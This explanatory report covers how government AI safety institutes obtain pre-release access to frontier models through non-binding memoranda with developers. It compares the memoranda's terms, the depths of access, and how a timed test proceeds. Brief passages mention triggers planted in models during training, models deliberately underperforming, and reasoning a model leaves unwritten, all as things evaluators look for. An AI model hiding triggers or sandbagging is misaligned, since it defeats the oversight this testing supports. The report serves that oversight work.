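# How AI safety institutes obtain access to frontier AI models through memoranda of understanding

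## Why governments have to ask for access

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. Its priority is to examine models before release, while there is still time to fix faults or warn the people they could harm. Most governments have no law that entitles them to this access, so their institutes have to ask for it. When a company agrees, the two sides often record their intentions in a memorandum of understanding, which is normally not legally binding.

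Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They run on servers controlled by their developers, the companies that trained them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Customers send text to a model over the internet and receive text back, but the developer usually keeps the model's weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces. Before release, outsiders can use a model only if the developer lets them. A tester's use of a model before its release to the public or to customers is usually called pre-deployment access.

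For most governments, the developer is also a foreign company. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. A state can still set conditions on what these companies sell in its own market. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would require frontier developers operating there to accept independent evaluation, but Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that the plan is not yet law. Even so, a state can police a product sold at home much more easily than an unreleased model in a data centre abroad.

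Governments can't learn everything they need by testing a released model as ordinary customers, partly because the public version has safeguards: training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of accounts. A tester who asks that version to break into a computer network may mostly learn how well it refuses. To measure what the model could do without these safeguards, testers need a version with some or all of them removed, and if the model stays on the company's servers, only the developer can supply one.

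An ordinary customer would have had trouble running a test that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made public in December 2026, in which the testers had disabled the models' safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. The network had no security staff watching it, which made the models' task easier.

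A government can also bypass the developer by studying open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run privately and modify without permission. But the AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A government that relied on downloads would therefore be studying models some months behind the frontier, and in cyber security, models can go from always failing a test to always passing it within a few months.

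Governments therefore need the developer's consent to access the newest closed models. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that UK AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, that it depends on developers' goodwill, and that only legislation would change this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached the same view and listed the lack of a power to require access among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety.

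### What a memorandum is

If a developer tells a government that it will hand over its next model for testing, then changes its mind a week before launch, the government's options depend on the legal form of the arrangement.

If the government and the developer had signed a contract, the government could sue for compensation or ask a court to order the developer to do what it had promised. If the developer needed a licence, as drug makers do for medicines, it could not sell the model without one, so refusing the test would prevent the launch. A licensing system normally rests on a statute, a law passed by a legislature, which binds every company it covers whether or not the company agreed. A statute can also require developers to give testers access, and fine those that refuse, without requiring a permit.

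Under a memorandum the government can complain. It can remind the company of what it signed, and it can tell the press, but it has no claim to take to court. (The title alone does not settle this. Courts in England look at the wording and at whether the parties meant to create legal obligations, so a document headed "memorandum" can bind, in whole or in part. Those between safety institutes and developers are generally written so as not to.)

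A memorandum of understanding lets a young institute start work quickly. Officials can sign one in weeks, without a bill in parliament, and get a named contact inside the company. The developer commits to little and gains testers who may know things about weapons or cyber attacks that a company cannot easily learn on its own. A public signature also makes it somewhat embarrassing for the developer to refuse access later. Whether that embarrassment would outweigh a launch date is harder to say, and probably varies by company and by year.

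Governments also sign memoranda with each other, and press releases make these easy to confuse with memoranda between governments and AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which has models to share. AISI also announced a deeper partnership with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. Two governments can exchange test methods, staff and findings under such arrangements, but they cannot give each other models, because the models belong to companies that have not signed.

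### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The voluntary system dates from the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union discussed testing in a smaller session with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China did not take part in that session.

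The outcome was a chair's statement, which the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) reproduces. Participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. They agreed that these tests should take place before and after deployment. Governments planned to build their own testing capacity and, when they could do so safely, to share results with other countries where a model would be used. In its press release, the UK government (2023) presented this as a move away from leaving companies as the sole judges of their own models' safety.

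The statement guarantees governments little access. It doesn't commit any company to hand over a model, and it contains no deadline, no minimum testing period and no remedy if a developer declines. It also gives the leading role to the government of the country where a model is developed. Governments recognised a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". Under a separate clause, countries where a model is deployed but not developed remain responsible for protecting their own citizens, but the clause gives them no means of seeing the model before it is deployed.

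According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four major developers went further than this text during the summit and agreed to open their systems to pre-deployment testing. If so, they agreed outside the published statement, and outsiders cannot check the terms. The same article cites a Politico report of late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British institute the access they had promised. The delay need not mean bad faith, since six months is a short time to work out a new and technically awkward procedure. But the public record contained no deadline, so nobody could hold the companies to one.

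Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, with the first task of having tests ready in time for the models due in 2024. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Japan founded the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024, and Singapore had an institute by the next summit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri now count ten countries besides Britain with similar bodies.

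Doubts about the voluntary basis arose almost as early. A week before that second summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, published *Safety first?*. It argued that the British institute's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe, and called for new statutory powers to replace the voluntary basis.

### Seoul, May 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the second summit, in Seoul, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These are the fullest promises that developers as a group have made to governments. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the complete text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

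Each company's core promise is to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds, meaning the levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and explains how it will stay below them. If it cannot reduce the risk enough, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. This is a strong commitment, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them.

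Governments come into the commitments at four points:

- When a company assesses a model's risks, it should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". Home governments are one example of an external evaluator, alongside independent third parties and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate".
- When it sets its thresholds, it should take input from trusted actors, including its home government, again as appropriate.
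- It should share with trusted actors, home governments among them, details too sensitive to publish.
- It should explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models.

None of these is a promise of access. A company can consider the results of a government test only if someone has already given the government a model to test, and the commitments don't specify who does that, when, or with which version. The third point covers information about models, so a developer could satisfy it with a written report. A company could satisfy the fourth by publishing the answer "not at all". The signatories also affirmed that they would carry out "external red-teaming", in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, but they could choose the outsiders themselves.

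The commitments define a company's "home government" as that of the country where it has its headquarters. For nine of the sixteen original signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, that is the United States. South Korea, which co-hosted the summit, is home to two, Naver and Samsung Electronics. Britain, the other host, is home to none. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent, Google, signed the commitments. Japan and Australia have none either.

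Read literally, the commitments give Britain, which has the most experienced testing institute, no named role in evaluating any of the models it most wants to test. It can take part as an independent third party or as a body that the American government deems appropriate. The list of evaluators is only illustrative, so developers are free to invite the British anyway, and several have. But access still depends on the developer's choice and, less visibly, on the American government not objecting.

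The British government was content with voluntary commitments at the time. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether they were enough, given the trouble over pre-release access, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### New names and new missions

In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, explained the change in a ministerial statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave freedom of speech, bias and discrimination to others. It gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and closer ties with the defence and intelligence community. Kyle also wanted it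 to help lead the testing of models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which in practice includes Chinese ones.

Kyle maintained that the new name described what the staff had always done. That is mostly right, though the Bletchley statement had included societal harms alongside national security, and the new remit excludes some of those harms. The institute's work still extends beyond military and police matters. It publishes research on how AI models persuade people, and Kyle's statement still included the danger that models might cause harm without any malicious user.

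The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. The department also gave it the tasks of assessing foreign AI systems and defending American companies against what the department considered burdensome regulation abroad. CAISI therefore has a stake in how foreign governments treat the American developers it works with, which British or Japanese testers have reason to bear in mind.

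Neither government gave its institute the power to demand models when renaming it. The British institute has since moved closer to the prime minister. Older descriptions, including the AI Security Institute's own, place it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government broke up in July 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, and the government's *AI Security Institute* page lists the Cabinet Office as its parent body. A government press release two days after the fact sheet, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, instead named the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two are compatible because the new office houses the Cabinet Office's core functions.

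The move may help the institute get responses from AI companies. At the end of November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, himself phoned the heads of AI companies. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked them to be transparent and offered the institute's help with independent evaluation of their models.

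## What the memoranda say and leave out

Between February 2025 and June 2026, governments and safety institutes in Britain, Japan, Australia and South Korea signed at least eleven memoranda with AI companies. Three British and two Australian memoranda are public in full. The others are known publicly only through a summary, an announcement or a news report. Only one of the five full texts includes access to models.

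### The British texts

Ministers signed the three British memoranda as general partnerships, each with a passage on safety. The first is the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed UK AISI at the time. Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it on 13 February 2025. Most of it concerns public services, research and the economy. One bullet point covers safety testing. It says the two sides "will continue their research collaboration" through Anthropic's existing partnership with UK AISI, to understand and reduce the risks of AI systems. This commits Anthropic to work it was already doing, which the memorandum does not describe.

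DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) has a section on technical information exchange. The parties "will collaborate" to understand and mitigate security risks, but every specific activity is listed after the words "may include": a larger partnership with UK AISI, a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research, and work on safeguards. OpenAI could do none of these and still comply with the text. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* called the memorandum's tasks "positive-sounding, but ultimately vague".

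The exception is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 11 December. It describes Google DeepMind as "providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models". This is a real commitment, though a loose one. "Priority" could mean ahead of the public, ahead of other governments or ahead of other researchers. Elsewhere in the same document British scientists get "priority access" to Google DeepMind's latest tools for science, where the phrase seems to mean an early place in the queue for a product. "Technical access" could mean a model without its safeguards or simply an account. The sentence has no reference to a release date, so if Google DeepMind let UK AISI in on the morning of a launch, it could defend that as priority access. (As with the Seoul commitments, the party to the document is the American parent,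 Google LLC.)

On the same day, UK AISI and Google DeepMind announced a separate research memorandum. Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists shared access to the company's "proprietary models, data and ideas". UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared access to data and ideas but omits models. The omission may be accidental. Either way, the memorandum is for research, such as work on monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and researchers can do much of that on a model that is already on sale.

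Press reports sometimes describe more access than the parties do. After Microsoft announced a partnership with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in May 2026, ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft, Google and xAI would give models to both the American and the British institutes for pre-deployment testing. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes a narrower partnership, with joint work on methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities, the effectiveness of safeguards, and how chatbots treat people in sensitive situations. The British part of Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* lists much the same work. Neither description mentions handing over a model. ITPro may have conflated the American and British arrangements, or Microsoft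 may give UK AISI early models without saying so publicly.

### Japan and South Korea

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) signs its memoranda itself. They deal with evaluation and security, and the published summaries don't mention data centres or public services. J-AISI's announcement of the signing, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), describes its memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic of 29 October 2025 as an agreement to exchange information and best practices on methods "for companies to evaluate" their models. Under that wording, the companies do the evaluating, so J-AISI could learn a good deal about how Anthropic tests its Claude models without ever testing them itself. Anthropic similarly described the memorandum as collaboration on evaluation methods and on following trends in the field.

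The wording for OpenAI is looser still. Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) describes a plan to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on evaluation, benchmarking and cyber security, and to exchange views on the safety needs of particular industries. As of August 2026, the institute's list of international activities, *活動(International)*, included only those two memoranda with developers.

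South Korea signed two safety memoranda in one week in June 2026. The first, between its AI Safety Institute and OpenAI, grew out of a general memorandum that the science ministry had signed with OpenAI in October 2025. DigitalToday reported that the institute and OpenAI would share knowledge of evaluation methods and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and exchange technical information for tests that reflect Korean language and society. They had not yet settled the tasks or the schedule. Bernama's *S. Korea becomes 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) mentioned a further meeting to finalise the details, which suggests that they signed before agreeing on much of the content.

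The second memorandum, between the ministry and Anthropic, comes closer to testing. According to DigitalToday, the Korean institute and Anthropic agreed to cooperate on safety evaluations of models and of autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). The ministry also plans red-teaming of these agents. Anthropic (2026) describes the work with the institute as evaluating "model safety in the Korean language". Korean-language tests are useful because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in another language, but the institute could run them on the version that any Korean customer can buy.

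### One clause in Australia

Australia signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on 1 April 2026. The Australian Government (2026) published the full text, so anyone can compare it with what each side told the public.

Clause 2.1, on safety, lists "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety and security institutions, including the Australian AISI, to promote a shared understanding of new capabilities, opportunities and risks. The clause has no main verb and depends on clause 1.4, in which the parties "intend to cooperate and align efforts" in the ways listed below it, so Anthropic has signed a statement that it intends to cooperate through these exchanges.

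Anthropic used firmer words when it announced the memorandum. It said it would share its findings on models' capabilities and risks, and would "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". It said this mirrored its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, where early access had helped governments form their own view of the technology. The statement by the Australian ministers Ayres and Charlton, *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, is more cautiously worded. It mentions Anthropic's intent to work with the institute on understanding advanced capabilities, but not joint evaluations.

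Suppose the Australian AISI learns that Anthropic will release a new model in six weeks.

Under clause 2.1, the institute's staff can ask Anthropic for a meeting and ask what the model does better than the last one, which dangers Anthropic has tested for, and how. Anthropic could satisfy the clause with a briefing, or perhaps by forwarding the safety report it publishes with a new model. Because the clause sets no deadline, it could do so after the launch. The staff could also ask for access to the model itself, since "collaborations" is broad enough to cover testing, but Anthropic could decline without contradicting anything it had signed.

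Anthropic's announcement supports a bigger request. The staff can ask which joint evaluation is planned, on which model, and who will run it, and they can ask for the company's findings. If a year passes with no joint evaluation, they can fairly complain in public that Anthropic has not done what it announced. But Anthropic could also satisfy this wording with a joint evaluation of a model already on sale, with all its safeguards in place. Its remark about early access concerns other countries. An Australian official could use it to argue for equal treatment with Britain, though Anthropic puts Japan in the same group as Britain, and the Japanese summary covers only information about methods.

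Neither sentence commits Anthropic to giving Australia a model with reduced safeguards, a minimum number of days for testing, or a delay in release if testers find something alarming. The more useful of the two sentences is from Anthropic's own announcement, which the company can revise without asking Australia.

Three weeks later Australia signed a memorandum with Microsoft (Australian Government, 2026). It has four clauses on safety and security, while Anthropic's has one main clause. Microsoft will discuss methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities, and it intends to work with the institute to study how people become emotionally dependent on chatbots. These clauses cover more topics, but the activities are still exchanges and research. Jane Livesey, who runs Microsoft in Australia and New Zealand, signed for the company. The final clause says Microsoft "may work with Microsoft Corporation",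 its American parent, where appropriate. An institute that wanted an unreleased model would presumably have to persuade the parent.

### The terms side by side

None of the public texts, summaries or descriptions includes a promise of access before release, a reduced-safeguard model, a deadline for supplying a model or a right to delay a launch. A memorandum can include access before release if the developer agrees. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements in August 2024 under which the US institute was to receive major new models both before and after release. The documents compare as follows on the other points.

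| Parties and date | What is public | Closest wording to model access | Publishing findings | Legal effect | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | Full text from DSIT | Continued research collaboration with UK AISI | No clause | "Not legally binding" | No term or exit clause |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Full text from DSIT | Possible expansion of the partnership with UK AISI | No clause | "Not legally binding" | No term or exit clause |
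| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Full text from DSIT | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | No clause | "Not legally binding" | After 36 months; no exit clause |
| UK AISI and Google DeepMind (research), December 2025 | Accounts by UK AI Security Institute and Isaac and Larter | Shared access to models, in the company's account only | Joint publications | Not stated | Not stated |
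| J-AISI and Anthropic, October 2025 | Summary by Japan AI Safety Institute | Information on evaluation methods | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| J-AISI and OpenAI, May 2026 | Summary by Japan AI Safety Institute | Views and insights on evaluation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Full text from Australian Government | "Technical exchanges and collaborations" | No clause | "Not intended to have legal effect" | No term or exit clause |
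| Australia and Microsoft, April 2026 | Full text from Australian Government | Technical exchanges and joint research | No clause | "Not intended to have legal effect" | No term or exit clause |
| South Korea's institute and OpenAI, June 2026 | News report by DigitalToday | Knowledge of evaluation methods and benchmarks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| South Korea and Anthropic, June 2026 | Accounts by DigitalToday and Anthropic | Cooperation on evaluating models and agents | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

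The Japanese and South Korean memoranda are probably non-binding too, but the public accounts do not make this clear. J-AISI calls each of its memoranda an "agreement", a word used for both binding and non-binding documents.

In practice, a missing exit clause makes it easier to leave. A contract would normally require notice, which would tell the other side that something had changed. A company that loses interest in a voluntary arrangement can withdraw without announcing it, for example by taking longer to answer emails. Google DeepMind's memorandum with Britain should run until about December 2028, but the term obliges neither side to do anything in the meantime. The British texts also have no clause for a change of department, so since DSIT's break-up they have depended on ministers and companies continuing to act on them.

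None of the public documents covers the publication of test results, apart from the joint publications planned under the British research memorandum. This gap could matter as soon as a test goes badly. If an institute finds that a model will help someone make a pathogen, it needs to know whether it may publish the finding, whether the company sees the draft first, and whether the company can remove passages. The company has a reasonable interest in these questions because a detailed report could teach attackers how to repeat the result, but it also has an interest in protecting its reputation.

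Britain's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI both include an aim to mitigate risks together. A tester could cite that aim when asking for a fix that would delay a release, but the developer would still decide whether to make it before the launch, after it, or not at all.

### Terms that may lie elsewhere

UK AISI has had far more access to models than most of these memoranda offer. Isaac and Larter date its testing with Google DeepMind to November 2023, two years before the memoranda of December 2025. Anthropic says the British and American institutes jointly evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, three months before the company signed with DSIT. UK AISI also says Anthropic and OpenAI gave it "in-depth model access", including tools and details of safeguards that are not public. Access that began before the published memoranda cannot have come from them. Either the companies gave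 it informally, or the working terms are in documents that outsiders have not seen.

There are good reasons to expect such documents. A company that gives outsiders an unreleased model will normally want them to sign a binding confidentiality agreement. The practical terms also change from model to model, such as which checkpoint the testers get, for how long, over what connection, how much they may use it, and what data they may keep. Staff on both sides can settle these terms without a minister or a chief executive, and would not want to renegotiate a public document each time. Publishing some details would also be harmful, because attackers could use instructions for turning off a model's filters and competitors could use a delivery date to predict a launch.

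The published texts leave room for separate agreements. DSIT's memorandum with OpenAI is "without prejudice to any binding agreements", which means it does not alter or override any binding agreement the parties may have. This is standard legal wording and does not show that such an agreement exists. The Anthropic text has the same words, and the Google DeepMind text extends them to future agreements. Australia's two memoranda expressly let the parties make separate arrangements. Under the Microsoft memorandum, these will have "their own governance, approvals and legal review", so the drafters expected that something more formal might follow.

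South Korea's science ministry described the country as the fourth whose safety institute has made a safety cooperation agreement with OpenAI, after the United States, Britain and Japan, according to a summary of its statement in MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026). But DSIT, not UK AISI, made the published British memorandum with OpenAI. The ministry may have counted DSIT's memorandum as the institute's, or it may have meant an agreement between OpenAI and UK AISI that neither has published.

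The July 2025 memorandum does not show that British access rests on goodwill alone, because OpenAI and UK AISI could also have an unpublished contract. Outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI has a binding duty to give UK AISI a model. If it does, they also cannot know whether the duty covers models before release, how long the testers get, what they may publish or how OpenAI could end it. Even a binding contract would apply only to the companies that chose to sign it.

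Some access also comes through programmes with different names. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Teams Up with OpenAI on Security Response*, South Korea's ministry joined OpenAI's Government and Trust-based Access Program in late May 2026 and announced that it had secured the company's latest models. The Korean institute signed its memorandum with OpenAI on evaluation methods about three weeks later. Someone who read only the memorandum would not learn of the ministry's earlier access.

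Freedom-of-information laws may not help much. In June 2026, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources released a set of emails with OpenAI (DISR 2026). They show in detail how officials and the company arranged a meeting at an AI summit in India and prepared for a publicity event, and they record that OpenAI removed the space for a government quote from a press release. The department withheld other pages entirely under sections 45 and 47(1)(b) of the Freedom of Information Act, which protect material given in confidence and information with commercial value. Nothing suggests that those pages concern access to models, but a company could ask for the same protection for a testing agreement and would have a decent case.

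### Safety testing alongside commercial deals

The British and Australian memoranda that mention safety institutes also cover data centres, start-ups, public services and, in OpenAI's case, defence. Companies and ministers have often put those subjects first. OpenAI (2025) announced its British memorandum as a partnership for "AI-driven growth", and Anthropic presented its own as a way to improve public services. Tim Ayres, the Australian industry minister, took the Anthropic memorandum as a sign that the country was "open for business". In *New agreement on AI collaboration with Microsoft*, the release announcing that agreement, Ayres and Charlton also welcomed a $25 billion investment by the company. Some memoranda have only, or almost only, commercial aims. MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, signed one with OpenAI to develop applied AI, train people and widen the use of the technology.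 The ministry put OpenAI's commitment at more than S$300 million.

Critics can object that this compromises the tester. If a government wants a company's data centres and plans to run its own services on the company's models, a damaging test result is awkward for both of them. Even if nobody orders a cover-up, a report could be worded more mildly or held back until a month after the signing ceremony. The suspicion dates from the first British memorandum, which the government announced together with UK AISI's change of name. Meyer (2025) put both developments in one headline, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. Amodei answered at the time that Anthropic would keep working closely with the institute to research and evaluate AI capabilities (ITPro, *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*).

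The memoranda partly address the risk that cooperation could affect government procurement. Under the Google DeepMind text, taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitive processes, and the parties do not intend to do anything that would create an organisational conflict of interest in later procurement. Australia's texts confer no preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. The two earlier British texts are weaker, and include only a short sentence stating that they do not prejudice future procurement decisions.

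These clauses are about favours to the company. They would help a rival that lost a contract argue that the government should have ignored the memorandum. The objection is mainly about pressure on the tester, which no clause in the five full texts addresses. None guarantees that the institute can report without the approval of officials who manage the commercial relationship.

A disclaimer also cannot remove the practical advantage of having worked together. DSIT later selected Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for job seekers. Anthropic wrote that this "builds on" the memorandum and that the two had been collaborating on AI in government services since signing it. The case shows how a partnership that includes safety research can lead to a contract, after which the government is both the company's customer and its tester.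 It is not evidence that the selection was unfair.

The case for combining the subjects is that the institutes have little to bargain with, while other parts of government can offer things developers want, such as customers, building sites and electricity. A minister discussing a data centre with a chief executive can also raise a delay in access to a model. The only memorandum available in full that promises access, Google DeepMind's, also lists many commercial and scientific projects, whereas the Japanese memoranda, which deal with evaluation and security, offer much less access. Signing a memorandum may also matter in itself. When South Korea was seeking to join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber security initiative, in May 2026, DigitalToday named the lack of a memorandum with the company as one reason the outcome was uncertain, along with opposition from the White House.

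A customer also has its own reasons to want honest tests. If the assistant on GOV.UK gave dangerous advice or leaked personal data, ministers would get the blame, so they should prefer to hear about a fault early, though they may be less keen for the public to hear about it.

On the evidence so far, the goodwill argument explains continued access better than initial access. UK AISI was testing Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's models before either company signed a wider partnership with DSIT, so those partnerships did not secure the first tests. They may have helped to continue or improve the tests. But a government that is counting on a company's investment also gives that company bargaining power, because the company can withhold the investment.

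No institute is publicly known to have softened a finding to protect a deal. UK AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra's ability to take over a simulated network while Britain had a partnership with OpenAI. That counts in its favour, although a report that a model is very capable can also be good advertising for its maker. A harder test would be a finding that the company disputes about a model the government is about to install. The published memoranda have no rule for who would decide what to do with such a finding.

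## Kinds of access and how a government test works

How much testers can learn about a model depends on what the developer lets them use and see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews the access companies have given outside testers and sorts it by depth. With black-box access, testers send the model text and read its replies. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal numbers and train it further. White-box access gives them access to all of its internals.

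People in the field do not use these labels consistently. Charnock and colleagues count access to a model without refusal training as black-box and the ability to train a model further as grey-box, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts both in a separate category called "outside-the-box". A developer and an institute that agreed on "grey-box access" could still disagree about what that includes, so it is safer to list what the testers get.

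### From an ordinary account to the weights

Any government can buy an ordinary account, which lets testers see what the public sees, with every safeguard in place. This is the right access for checking whether a chatbot misleads voters, and it costs the developer nothing. But the safeguards hide what the model could do without them, and Charnock and colleagues add that the usual limits on how fast a customer can send requests may stop testers from collecting enough results to be statistically reliable. The model is also already on sale, so other people may have found a danger by the time testers do.

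Testers with early access to an unreleased model can report alarming findings while the developer still has time to change the model or delay its launch. The developer gives testers access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. If the safeguards are on, they still hide the model's underlying ability. The developer may also keep training the model, so the checkpoint can differ from the version customers get. The company's engineers have to set up a private connection and answer questions in what are probably their busiest weeks, and competitors could learn from a leak what the company plans to release and when.

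To supply a reduced-safeguard model, the developer can switch off the filters around it or provide a "helpful-only" version, which it never trained to refuse. Developers frequently supply such models to CAISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). If testers also have the version with safeguards, they can run the same tasks on both and measure how much the safeguards contribute. They learn little about how well the finished product is protected from the reduced-safeguard model alone. That model would also be much more useful to a criminal. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious tester could use it for a cyber attack, so the developer has to trust the institute's staff and computers.

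Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often keep some or all of that text from customers. Testers who can read it have a better chance of telling whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it refused. The text is incomplete, since a model can reach an answer for reasons it never writes down. Developers can also share details of their safeguards, including how the filters fit together, what they should block, and how suspicious they rated each message. Testers can then go straight to the likely weak points. But they may find weaknesses that no outsider could have found, so a long list of weaknesses does not mean that the public product is easy to abuse. Explaining the design also takes engineers' time, and the documents would greatly help attackers if they leaked.

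Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. It can bring out abilities that testers miss with prompts alone, so it gives a more reliable estimate of the most a model could do. This matters especially when customers can fine-tune the model too. However, a success may not show what the original model could do, because the extra training may have taught it something new. The developer also has to run training jobs for an outsider and protect both the tester's data and the modified model, which may be more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning in the same class as access to log-probabilities, which are the model's estimates of how likely each possible next piece of text is. Testers need fewer runs to get a precise result with log-probabilities, but they could also use them to work out the model's size and architecture, which developers may want to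 keep secret.

The deepest access is to the weights. Testers who can examine them and the activity inside the model can look for things that may never show in its text, such as a hidden trigger planted during training or signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. Researchers have found harmful behaviour this way in open models, but in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues reported that no outside tester had yet tried it on a closed one. Testing the weights alone doesn't show how the model behaves in the finished product, with its filters and tools. Sharing weights also poses the greatest security risk, because anyone who copies them can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which testers run any analysis on the model without copying its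 weights.

Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer the middle of this range: fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the filters' responses, a detailed account of the company's own test methods, and at least 20 working days. They worked from public information, so they may have underestimated the access some testers get privately. Outside testers generally get less than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that they can often only send text in and read text out, and that their access depends on the developer's discretion.

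### One test against a launch date

Suppose UK AISI has ten working days to test a checkpoint before the developer launches the model. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes a testing procedure with three tiers. Testers move up a tier when the results so far worry or surprise them.

Before the checkpoint arrives, the two sides agree which dangers to test for, which safeguards will be off and who will see the results. UK AISI's priorities in 2024 were to test whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons or cyber attacks, how they affect people and society, whether they could act on their own, and how strong their safeguards were. The institute also wanted to define which results would cross a danger threshold, which is much easier to do before anyone has seen a result. If the talks overrun, there is less time for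 testing unless the developer delays the launch.

On the first Monday, the testers connect the checkpoint to their software, check that it responds normally and start the lightest tier of automated tests. The model answers questions, and a second AI model marks the answers against criteria that experts wrote. The tested model also attempts practical tasks, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a computer system. UK AISI estimated that these tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. In this example, the lightest tier could take all the available time.

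If early results look worrying, the testers can start the second tier before they finish the paperwork. Over another week or two, they adjust prompts and tools to improve the model's performance as much as they can, study individual successes and failures, and bring in some specialists. In the third tier, which can take several weeks, specialists try at length to get dangerous help from the model, and researchers may compare how well people do a harmless stand-in task with and without the model. The developer would have to postpone the launch to make time for the third tier.

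UK AISI and the research organisation Apollo had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. They contrast this with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

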